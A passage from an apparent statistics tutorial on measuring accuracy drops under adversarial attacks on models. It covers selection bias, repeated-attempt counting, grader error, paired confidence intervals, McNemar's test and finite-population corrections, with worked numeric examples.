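Multiple-choice questions allow a solution that takes less compute. If the model answers with a single letter, the researcher can score each item by the probability the model gives to the correct letter, which removes the randomness. Dubrovsky and colleagues already used these probabilities in their attack, but they scored only the letter the model chose.

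Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the randomness of answers, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choices, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. In a true-or-false test with uniformly spread success probabilities, a temperature of zero turns every probability above one half into certain success and every other into certain failure. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller than with one random answer per item, and repeating the answers no longer reduces it. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from the randomness of answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

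The temperature can also change the score itself. Suppose a model's probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Its expected accuracy is 67% when answers are sampled and 75% at temperature zero. At zero, an edit that lowers the probability of a correct answer from 51% to 49% turns a right answer into a wrong one, while an edit that lowers it from 95% to 55% leaves the answer correct. The accuracy drop measured at zero may therefore be larger or smaller than the drop at the temperature people use.

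Repeated answers can also be identical because of caching. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models grade answers three times each, and 99.8% of the repeats were initially exact copies. The service that relayed the requests had stored the first response and returned it again. Anand noticed only because the log recorded an identifier for each response. In the same work, human coders found that only 16.7% of the papers they examined stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

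### Keeping only the items answered correctly

When researchers attack only the items the model answered correctly in one clean run, accuracy on those items starts at 100% by construction, so every later error appears to be caused by the attack. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, some of those errors would have happened without the attack.

Take success probabilities p spread uniformly between 0 and 1 again. The chance that a random item is answered correctly in the first run is the average of p, which is 1/2. The chance that it is answered correctly in two separate runs is the average of p², which is 1/3. Among the items kept after the first run, the share answered correctly in the second is therefore:

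(1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

The kept items are those that the model got right on the first run. On a second run with no attack, accuracy on them falls from 100% to 67%, because they include some that the model usually gets wrong but happened to get right. The discarded items include some that the model usually gets right, so accuracy on them would rise from 0% to 33%. Accuracy over all items stays at 50%.

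For any other distribution of success probabilities p with mean m, accuracy on the kept items in the second run is m + Var(p)/m. The uniform case produces a larger drop than most benchmarks would. Wang found that real success probabilities fit a U-shaped curve, the Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution, in which most items are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The formula then simplifies to (1 + m)/2, which gives 90% for a model with a clean accuracy of 80%.

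In the example of 500 items, suppose the researchers attack only the 400 that the model answered correctly at first, and it answers 300 of them correctly under attack. The reported attack success rate is 25%. The model would be expected to get 360 of the 400 right on a second clean run, so 10 of those 25 points would appear without an attack. Reporting the drop over all 500 items doesn't solve the problem if the researchers count the other 100 as wrong in both conditions. The drop is then 20 points, of which 8 come from the selection.

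To fix this, researchers can still use the first clean run to choose the items, but they should compare accuracy under attack with a second clean run on the same items instead of with 100%. Alternatively, they can attack all 500 items, including those the model first got wrong, and have the model answer each one again. Worst-case scoring has the same flaw as filtering, since it requires a correct clean answer and then another correct answer, so it also needs a second clean run as a control.

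A stricter filter reduces the false drop only slowly. In the uniform case, items answered correctly in all r clean runs have an expected accuracy of (r + 1)/(r + 2) in the next run. Requiring three correct answers still leaves a false drop of 20 points, and requiring ten leaves about 8 points.

At zero temperature, a second clean run should repeat the first, but the model may still be close to changing its answer on some items, and almost any edit to those could change it. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that details such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect on average performance, and suggests that different perturbations act largely as interchangeable sources of noise. A useful control is therefore a harmless edit of about the same size as the attack's, chosen without looking at the model's answer. The difference between the drops under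 the attack and the control shows what the search for damaging edits adds.

### Counting any failure in k attempts

Attacks on language models often try many versions of a question, and the item counts as broken if any version produces a wrong answer. This rule produces failures even if the versions are no harder than the original. If the model answers correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − pᵏ. With p = 0.95 and k = 10, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table gives the calculated share of broken items for other values of p and k, assuming p is the same for every item.

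| Success per attempt | Fail at least once in 5 | In 10 | In 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 99% |

Average accuracy doesn't determine how many unaltered items a model will fail at least once in k attempts. If the model always answers 95% of the items correctly and always fails the rest, 5% fail at least once, however many attempts it gets. If accuracy varies across items according to Wang's U-shaped distribution, with the same average, about 14% fail at least once in ten attempts. Researchers therefore have to measure this rate by giving the model k attempts at each unaltered item and counting the item as failed if any attempt fails, as they do for the attack.

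Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same point about red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system behave in undesirable ways. They argue that comparing success in one attempt with success in at least one of many is meaningless, because they are different quantities. An input that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. In one of their experiments, repeating each unaltered request 50 times at a high temperature succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, also counting any success in about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but most of that 88% may have required no special method.

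The attack and the control have to use the same temperature. In another experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, raising the temperature barely changed the success rate of a single attempt over most of the range, but it increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success on each attempt instead of almost no chance, which made at least one success over many attempts more likely.

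Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a control of this kind for an attack on mathematics questions. They attacked only questions that the target model had first answered correctly. A language model rewrites each question up to 15 times. In a separate step, it checks that the meaning is unchanged and that the target's answer is wrong, and the attack stops at the first rewrite that meets both conditions. In the control, the target answered the unaltered question as many times as the attack had queried the target.

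| Target model | Benchmark | Failed under repetition alone | Failed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 68% | 94% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 78% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 39% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MATH-500 | 42% | 63% |

The attack broke more questions than repetition did in every case, but the figures Hou and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that the attack causes most of the failures. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, reported accuracy fell 51 points, from 83% to 32%. Repetition alone would account for about 33 of those points and leave 19 for the attack. For the LLaMA model, repetition would account for 31 of the 43 points lost.

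This subtraction is only approximate, because the control was not fully matched. The repeated answers used a temperature of 0.6, while the main attack results used a temperature of zero, where repeating an unaltered question should change nothing. The control may also have stopped too early. On GSM8K, the attack needed an average of 4.4 queries to break a question for the LLaMA model. If the control stopped at the same count, it had fewer chances than the 15 the attack was allowed. A matched control uses the same temperature, maximum number of attempts and stopping rule as the attack.

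Retesting the altered questions can also help separate a real weakness from a chance failure. Hou and colleagues ran each successful rewrite five more times and found that the models answered correctly in 41% to 54% of cases. They take this as evidence that the weaknesses are reproducible, and it does show that many failures recur. But it also shows that a question counted as broken was often one the model could answer about half the time. Measuring how much harder the rewrites are would require running the original versions of the same questions five more times at the same temperature.

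They also compared their attack with ready-made GSM-Symbolic variants, which were not tailored to the target models, using the same number of attempts. The untailored variants broke 91% of questions for one model and 58% for the other, while the attack broke 94% and 62%. Both GSM-Symbolic percentages are multiples of 1/33, so the comparison may have used as few as 33 questions. At that size, the 58% would have a margin of about ±17 points, far too wide to show whether the tailored search helped.

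Some methods include the control in the test. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) first collects repeated answers to the unaltered question to measure how much they vary, then tests whether answers to the altered question differ by more than that. In its case study, smaller models gave more variable answers, so the control is especially important for the small open models that researchers often attack.

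### Grading errors that differ between conditions

A grader decides whether each answer is right, and it may be a simple program or another language model. Errors in grading are harmless to the comparison only in limited circumstances. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for an attack with true success rate α:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Its TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one system and 76% and 16% on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Equal accuracy doesn't prevent this bias, because the balance between the two kinds of error differs.

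The same formula works for accuracy, with α as the true share of correct answers. If the grader has the same error rates with and without the attack, the measured drop equals the true drop times (TPR − FPR), which understates it. If the error rates differ, measured accuracy can drop even when true accuracy doesn't. For example, if true accuracy is 80% in both conditions, but the grader rejects 2% of correct answers to the original questions and 8% of correct answers to the altered ones, measured accuracy falls from 78.4% to 73.6%, a false drop of 4.8 points.

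An attack can easily cause such a difference by changing the form of an answer. Dubrovsky and colleagues allowed their target models to produce only one token, a short piece of text, and scored a response without a valid letter as wrong. Their attacks could also edit the instruction. If an edit led a model to begin with "The answer is" instead of a letter, the response would be marked wrong even if the model was about to name the right option. Longer limits pose a similar risk. Hou and colleagues capped most answers at 1,024 tokens, so a rewritten question that prompts longer reasoning could push the final answer past the limit.

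Hou and colleagues checked their graders against human judgement. For the original questions, they reviewed 400 answers. Their language-model grader accepted 95.6% of the correct answers and 2.4% of the wrong ones, while a rule-based program accepted 93.4% and 0.8%. For the attack, they reviewed only reported successes, and judged that in 117 of 120 the question had kept its meaning and the answer was wrong. This is good evidence that few reported successes are false, but it doesn't show how many real successes the checker missed, so the two sets of error rates can't be compared.

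False alarms matter more when any failure in k attempts counts as a failure for the item. A grader that wrongly reports a failure in 1% of attempts will do so at least once in 15 attempts for about 14% of items, if its errors are independent. The human review suggests that false alarms did not affect that many items in Hou and colleagues' study, but a less accurate grader could by itself produce much of a reported drop.

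Adding more items doesn't reduce grader bias either. Anand analysed 350,000 judgements by language models and separated the variation due to items from the variation due to graders that favour particular systems. The second kind shrinks as the number of graders grows, but it doesn't depend on the number of items. The same could apply when comparing attacked and clean answers, if a grader is consistently harsher on one of them.

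To correct the bias, researchers can have people check a random sample of answers from each condition, including some marked right and some marked wrong, and estimate TPR and FPR separately. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate as (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). In the two-system example, this turns both 60% and 46% back into 50%. The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimated from a sample and the division magnifies any mistake in them. With 400 checked answers, an error rate near 5% has a margin of about ±2 points, which matters little for a 20-point drop but a great deal for a 3-point drop.

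## Putting a confidence interval on the accuracy drop

In the example, clean accuracy is 80% with a margin of ±3.5 points, and robust accuracy is 60% with a margin of ±4.3. Both accuracies come from the same 500 items, so the margin of the 20-point drop is neither of these figures nor their sum. A subset with too many easy items tends to raise both accuracies, and much of that error cancels in the subtraction. How much cancels depends on which items the model got right with and without the attack, which can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone.

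### The paired table

Each item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model answered it correctly without the attack and whether it did so under attack. The counts below are one way to get 400 correct answers without the attack and 300 under it.

| | Correct under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without attack | a = 270 | b = 130 | 400 |
| Wrong without attack | c = 30 | d = 70 | 100 |
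| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

Of n items, let a be the number the model gets right both with and without the attack, b the number it gets right only without the attack, and c the number it gets right only under attack. The b + c items whose correctness differs between the two conditions are called discordant. Clean accuracy is (a + b)/n and robust accuracy is (a + c)/n, so the drop is (b − c)/n.

To get the standard error, give each item the difference between its clean score and its attacked score. A lost item gets +1, a gained item −1 and every other item 0. The average of these differences is the drop, (b − c)/n. Their squares are 1 for discordant items and 0 for the rest, so the average square is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

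variance = (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n²

Dividing by n gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the standard error of the drop:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For the table above, this is √(160 − 20)/500 = 0.0237, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±4.6 points. If the model had instead lost 100 items under attack and gained none, the drop would still be 20 points, but the margin would be √(100 − 20)/500 × 1.96, or ±3.5 points. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, we add their variances, and the margin is √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/500) × 1.96, or ±5.5 points, in both cases.

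Miller recommends the paired calculation whenever two sets of scores come from the same questions. Miller's more general version divides the standard deviation of the item differences by √n. Researchers need this version if they average several answers per item, because the differences can then take values such as 0.25. If the items come in clusters, the clustered standard error described earlier also applies to the differences.

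### Worst-case scoring

Under worst-case scoring, an item that the model got wrong at first can never count as robust, so c is zero by definition. The drop is then simply b/n, the share of all items that the attack broke, and its standard error reduces to the formula for a single accuracy:

standard error = √(D(1 − D)/n), where D is the drop

With D = 0.2 and n = 500, this gives the ±3.5 points calculated above.

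Worst-case scoring gives a smaller margin, but it can also change the drop itself. For the table with 130 lost items and 30 gained, it would count only 270 items as robust. Robust accuracy would be 54% instead of 60%, and the drop would be 26 ± 3.8 points instead of 20 ± 4.6. These two intervals describe different quantities. If the model's answers vary between runs, the 26 points also include items that the model would have failed on a second clean run.

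### When only the two accuracies are published

Many papers report the two accuracies and the number of items but not b and c. A reader can still work out the narrowest and widest possible margins. If the number of correct answers falls from 400 to 300, b must be 100 more than c. The gained items must be among the 100 that the model first got wrong, so c lies between 0 and 100. The table gives the margin for four values of c in that range.

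| Gained (c) | Lost (b) | Correlation between clean and attacked scores | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.61 | ±3.5 |
| 30 | 130 | 0.31 | ±4.6 |
| 60 | 160 | 0 | ±5.5 |
| 100 | 200 | −0.41 | ±6.6 |

The published figures therefore show only that the margin is between ±3.5 and ±6.6 points. For any other study in which accuracy fell, c is between zero and either the number of items answered wrongly without the attack or the number answered correctly under it, whichever is smaller.

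In most attack studies, the true margin should be in the upper half of the table. The independent calculation is exact when c is 60. In that case, the model gets 60% of items right under attack whether it first got them right or wrong, so an item's clean result does not help predict its attacked result. Normally an item that is hard without an attack is also hard with one, and ±5.5 is then too wide. A reader who wants one cautious figure can use ±5.5, but it is not a strict upper limit.

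The correlations in the table connect these results to another formula that Miller gives, for readers who have the two standard errors and the correlation r between the item scores:

standard error of the drop = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If SE₁ and SE₂ are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives the reduction as one third, but this appears to be a mistake, since the variance in the example falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

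In one published case, Qwen2-7B's accuracy fell from 74% to 52% on 285 MMLU questions. If those questions were a random sample, the margin on the 22-point drop would be between ±4.8 and ±9.7 points, and treating the two accuracies as independent would give ±7.7. The drop is clearly above zero with any of these margins. Testing whether it exceeds the 15-point drop from character-level edits would require the results of both attacks on each question.

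If a paper states the denominator of its attack success rate, the reader can use the rate to calculate b, the number of items that went from right to wrong, and c, the number that went from wrong to right. Suppose a paper reports that accuracy on 500 items fell from 80% to 60% and that the attack succeeded on 32.5% of the items the model first answered correctly. Then b is 32.5% of 400, or 130, and c must be 30 because the net drop is 100 items. If the success rate were 25%, b would be 100 and c would be zero.

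These bounds assume that both accuracies come from the same items. They don't apply when researchers measure clean accuracy on the full benchmark and robust accuracy on a subset, as in the DiffPure study.

### The relative drop

Some papers divide the drop by clean accuracy, which gives a relative drop of 20/80 = 25% in the example. Under worst-case scoring, the relative drop equals the attack success rate among the initially correct items, b/(a + b). Its standard error is that of a proportion among 400 items, √(0.25 × 0.75/400) = 0.0217, which gives a margin of ±4.2 points.

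When the attack also gains items, the relative drop is no longer a simple proportion. The delta method, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near the estimate, then gives a usable formula. If r is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the relative drop is 1 − r and its standard error is:

standard error = √(a(1 − r)² + br² + c)/(a + b)

With a = 270, b = 130, c = 30 and r = 0.75, the margin is ±5.4 points. With c = 0, the formula gives ±4.2 again, so in that case chance variation in the number of initially correct items does not change the margin. Dividing the margin of the absolute drop by 0.8 gives ±5.8 instead of ±5.4, because it treats clean accuracy as known exactly.

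### McNemar's test

A confidence interval shows how large the drop might be. A significance test checks only whether a drop as large as the one observed could easily have arisen if the attack made no difference on average. With 500 items, the answer is obvious for a 20-point drop but not for a drop of two or three points.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items. If the attack were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, each discordant item would be a coin toss between lost and gained, so b would follow a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and a probability of one half. The items in groups a and d came out the same both times and carry no information about the direction of the change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the usual statistic, which has approximately a standard normal distribution when there is no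 real drop:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Suppose a weak attack on 500 items turns 20 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers correct, so that accuracy falls from 80% to 77.6%. Then z = 12/√28 = 2.27, and the p-value is 0.023. The paired interval for the drop is 2.4 ± 2.1 points, which also excludes zero.

The ordinary test for two proportions would compare 400 of 500 with 388 of 500 as if they came from two separate groups of items, giving a p-value of 0.35. It allows for the possibility that one group was harder than the other, which can't happen here because the items are the same. The chi-square test on the two accuracies has the same fault. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of methods for assessing clinical AI models, explains that chi-square assumes independent observations, while McNemar's test is built for cases such as two classifiers run on one dataset.

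Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often several versions of the test would wrongly report a difference at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version adds up binomial probabilities instead of using the normal curve, and the mid-p version subtracts half the probability of the observed result from each one-sided p-value.

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | p-value for 20 lost, 8 gained (calculated) |
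|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% | 0.023 |
| With continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0.038 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.036 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0.024 |

The exact version's rates never exceeded 5%, but they were so far below it that the test misses real differences. The normal approximation exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by much. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p for any situation, and the normal approximation for anyone who can accept slightly exceeding 5%. In a large attack study, the choice depends more on the number of discordant items than on n. With 160 discordant items, as in the main example, every version gives an extremely small p-value. With 10 or 20, the versions can disagree, even if the study attacked 500 items. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* (2017) switches to mid-p when there are fewer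 than 20 discordant items.

McNemar's test is meaningful only if the researchers attack every item and score both runs the same way. If a model's answers vary at random and the attack does nothing, an item is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so b and c are equal on average. Worst-case scoring forces c to zero, and so does attacking only the items the model first got right. Five lost items out of 500 would then give a mid-p value of 0.03, although a second clean run could easily lose as many. Either method needs the control run described earlier.

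### Is the normal approximation good enough?

The intervals so far assume that the estimate is normally distributed around its target. The central limit theorem justifies this for averages of many independent results but gives no minimum number. Miller considers the approximation suitable for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

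To test the approximation, Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. They chose not to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, but they accept that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Their main simulations stop at 100 questions, so the result for 500 has to be calculated.

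The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and much of the shortfall comes from the two ends of the range. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, coverage is 94.3%. Coverage is worse at the ends because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. If a model would fail on 1% of items but happens to fail on fewer in the sample, the estimated failure rate and the standard error are both too low, so the interval is too narrow.

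The next table gives coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution, for a single share measured on 500 items. The share can be an accuracy or, under worst-case scoring, the accuracy drop. The last column is for the Wilson interval, explained below.

| True share | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 93% | 95% |
| 1% | 87% | 96% |

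At 500 items, the objection therefore hardly affects the example, where accuracy drops 20 points, from 80% to 60%. It does matter when an attack brings an undefended model down to 1% accuracy, or when a strong defence loses only 1% of its items. By symmetry, the same holds for shares of 95% and 99%. It also matters when researchers split the 500 items by subject or class, since ten subjects leave 50 items each. Bowyer and colleagues make this point about large benchmarks with many small sub-tasks.

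### Wilson and Bayesian intervals for one proportion

The normal interval asks how far the target could be from the observed share s, using the standard error at s. The Wilson interval instead tries every candidate value p and keeps those for which s would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at p. Solving that condition for p gives:

centre = (s + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)/(1 + z²/n)

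Here z is 1.96. The interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than s is, and the interval never extends below 0% or above 100%. For the robust accuracy of 60% on 500 items, this interval runs from 55.6% to 64.2%, while the normal interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the data were collected. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k successes in n items, the posterior, or updated distribution, is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. With 500 items, the uniform prior is equivalent to adding only one success and one failure. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the target, given the prior.

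The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or the beta posterior for that reason. The table shows intervals calculated with all four methods, in percentage points, for the drop under worst-case scoring, where the drop is a single proportion.

| Method | 100 of 500 items broken | 3 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
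|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.5 to 23.5 | −0.1 to 1.3 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 16.7 to 23.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 16.6 to 23.8 | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Beta posterior | 16.7 to 23.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 0.0 to 0.7 |

The choice of interval makes almost no difference when the attack breaks 100 items. When it breaks three, the normal interval includes negative drops, which are impossible under worst-case scoring, and its upper end is too low. When it breaks none, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the study had proved that the attack never works.

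With no successes at all, the natural question is how high the true rate could be, and a one-sided limit answers it directly. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in 500 items would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%

A quick approximation of this limit is 3/n, so an attack that breaks none of 500 randomly chosen items could still break up to about 60 items in a benchmark of 10,000. The same limit applies to robust accuracy if no item survives the attack. If a model resisted a forced-sentence attack on all 25 images, the number Schlarmann and colleagues used for each sentence, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

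### Intervals when the attack both loses and gains items

Wilson and beta intervals apply to one proportion, so they don't fit a drop that combines lost and gained items. A common alternative is the bootstrap. The researcher draws 500 items with replacement from the 500 in the study, recalculates the drop, repeats this thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of those drops as the interval. Each draw must keep an item's clean and attacked results together to preserve the pairing.

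The bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can only resample outcomes that are in the data. If no item changed, no item changes in any resample, and the interval has zero width, just like the normal one. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow in small samples, much like the normal ones.

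Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more than a dozen types of confidence interval for paired right-or-wrong scores while developing evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method automatically. The simulations used samples of 15 to 100 items. Some used invented distributions, including ones in which nearly all the discordant items go in one direction, and others used random subsets of real benchmark results. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals with 100 items.

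| Method | Invented data | Real benchmark data |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Bonett–Price | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method | 95.7% | 96.2% |

In the same simulations, intervals computed as if the two sets of scores were independent covered the true difference 98.5% of the time with 100 items from real benchmarks. This confirms that ignoring the pairing usually makes intervals too wide.

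Arawjo advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 items and writes that no version of it reached 95% coverage on paired binary data. This is true of the invented data, but several versions reached 95% with 100 items from real benchmarks. The invented cases are still relevant because an attack usually produces lopsided results. In one of them, 8% of items change, all in the same direction, which means about eight discordant items in a sample of 100. An attack that breaks 100 of 500 items provides far more information, so the low coverage shouldn't carry over, but the interval for an attack that breaks only five may well have the same problem.

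Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, whose coverage never fell below 90% in any scenario. A rival method gave narrower intervals on average, but its coverage fell to 80% in the worst case. Bonett–Price uses the paired formula but adds 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to n before calculating the drop and its standard error. For 130 lost items and 30 gained, this gives 19.9 ± 4.7 points instead of 20 ± 4.6. If no item changed in either direction, it gives 0 ± 0.55 points instead of an interval of zero width. It is a sensible default for 500 items because it barely changes the result when the ordinary formula works and still gives a usable answer when that formula fails.

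The paired Bayesian method needs more care at this size because, according to Arawjo, it deteriorates beyond about 125 items. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, then weights each by how well it fits the data. It probably deteriorates because nearly all the draws fit a larger dataset poorly. By a rough calculation, only about ten draws have substantial weight in the example with 500 items, far too few to locate the ends of an interval.

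Researchers can avoid this by drawing from the posterior directly. Bowyer and colleagues do so for another statistic based on a four-way table, and the same approach works for the paired table. With a uniform prior over the four shares, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several categories, with parameters a + 1, b + 1, c + 1 and d + 1. Each draw is a possible set of four shares, and subtracting the share gained from the share lost gives a possible drop. For the example, the result is 19.8 ± 4.6 points, almost the same as with the ordinary formula. Unlike a confidence interval, the draws also give the probability that the true drop exceeds a chosen size. In the example, the probability that it exceeds 15 points is about 98%, given the uniform prior and a random choice of items.

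## Estimating the full-benchmark figure from the subset

The standard errors so far treat the 500 items as independent draws from an unlimited supply. A published benchmark is finite, so attacking 500 of its items leaves fewer unknown results than those formulas assume. Researchers can also run the model on every item without an attack, which takes little extra compute. They can use the benchmark's finite size and these unattacked results to narrow the interval for the full-benchmark figure.

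### The finite-population correction

Researchers normally draw a subset without replacement, so no item appears twice. This makes the draws slightly negatively correlated, because after an item with a high score the remaining items average a little lower. Let σ² be the variance of the N item scores and c the covariance between any two draws. If the researchers drew all N items, the total would be the same every time, so its variance would be zero:

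Nσ² + N(N − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −σ²/(N − 1)

The average over n items then has this variance:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)c)/n² = (σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The factor σ²/n is the usual variance for independent draws. The square root of the other factor is the finite-population correction, which multiplies the standard error and the margin:

finite-population correction = √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The correction is 1 when the subset is a single item and 0 when it is the whole benchmark. The table gives calculated 95% margins for 500 attacked items, with the drop under worst-case scoring.

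| Items in the benchmark | Correction | Margin for a robust accuracy of 60% | Margin for a drop of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | ±3.0 | ±2.5 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K's test set) | 0.79 | ±3.4 | ±2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | ±4.1 | ±3.3 |
| 10,000 (CIFAR-10's test set) | 0.97 | ±4.2 | ±3.4 |
| 50,000 (ImageNet's validation set) | 0.995 | ±4.3 | ±3.5 |

The correction matters for GSM8K, where 500 items are 38% of the test set, but hardly matters for the two image benchmarks. When a benchmark has more than a few thousand items, the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of items attacked rather than their share of the benchmark.

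The correction applies only if the target is the score on the published benchmark. A claim about the wider population of questions needs the uncorrected margin. The correction also can't correct for non-random sampling. If the researchers drew whole clusters of equal size, n and N are the numbers of clusters instead of items.

If the target is the model's average score over many runs, the correction shrinks only the variance from choosing items, not the variance from randomness in the model's answers. In the earlier case, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one answer to each of 500 GSM8K questions gives a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.2 without the correction. Applying the correction to the whole variance would give 1.8 points, which is too low.

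### Using clean results from the full benchmark

Suppose researchers run the model without an attack on every item and find a clean accuracy of exactly 80%. They then attack 500 random items. The model answers 400 of these correctly without the attack and 300 under it, using worst-case scoring. The survival rate, the share of initially correct items that stay correct under attack, is 300/400 = 75%. All four methods in the table estimate a robust accuracy of 60%, but their calculated margins differ.

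| Method | Standard error for a large benchmark | Margin, large benchmark | Margin, N = 1,319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the subset alone | √(0.6 × 0.4/500) | ±4.3 | ±3.4 |
| Full clean accuracy minus the subset's drop | √(0.2 × 0.8/500) | ±3.5 | ±2.8 |
| Full clean accuracy times the survival rate | 0.8 × √(0.75 × 0.25/400) | ±3.4 | ±2.7 |
| The same, with all 500 attacks on clean-correct items | 0.8 × √(0.75 × 0.25/500) | ±3.0 | ±2.2 |

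The full clean results help because they show whether the subset is easier or harder than the benchmark. Suppose clean accuracy is 80% on the subset and 78% on the full benchmark, and robust accuracy on the subset is 60%. Using the subset alone, the estimate of robust accuracy on the full benchmark is 60%. Subtracting the subset's 20-point drop from 78% gives 58%, and multiplying 78% by the subset's survival rate (60/80, or 75%) gives 58.5%.

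Multiplying is slightly better because subtraction overcorrects. When a subset contains one clean-correct item too many, subtraction removes a whole item from the robust count, but that count is too high by only 0.75 items on average, since a quarter of clean-correct items fail under attack.

This overcorrection gets worse as the attack gets stronger. If the survival rate is below 50%, subtracting the drop is less precise than ignoring the full clean results. Suppose the model gets 400 of the 500 items right without the attack and 100 with it, a survival rate of 25%. The subset's robust accuracy of 20% has a margin of ±3.5 points, compared with ±4.3 for subtraction and ±3.4 for multiplication.

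The best design is to attack only items that the model answered correctly in the full clean run, because under worst-case scoring the result for every other item is already known. In the example, using the 500 attacks this way halves the variance compared with using the subset alone, as attacking 1,000 random items would. The researchers have to draw the 500 at random from all the clean-correct items and use the same prompt, settings and model version in both runs. If answers vary at random, they also need the second clean run described earlier.

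When the attack can turn wrong answers into right ones and those answers count, the researchers have to attack both groups. In the earlier table with 130 lost and 30 gained items, the model answers 270 of the 400 clean-correct items and 30 of the 100 clean-wrong items correctly under attack. Weighting each group by its share of the full benchmark gives:

0.8 × 270/400 + 0.2 × 30/100 = 60%

The margin is ±4.1 points, only slightly narrower than the ±4.3 from the subset alone. Subtracting the drop gives a wider margin of ±4.6. Shifting attacks from one group to the other would barely reduce the margin, because the current split is already close to the best one, about 402 to 98. Attacking only clean-correct items would give the worst-case figure of 54%.

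### Clean and attacked scores from different samples

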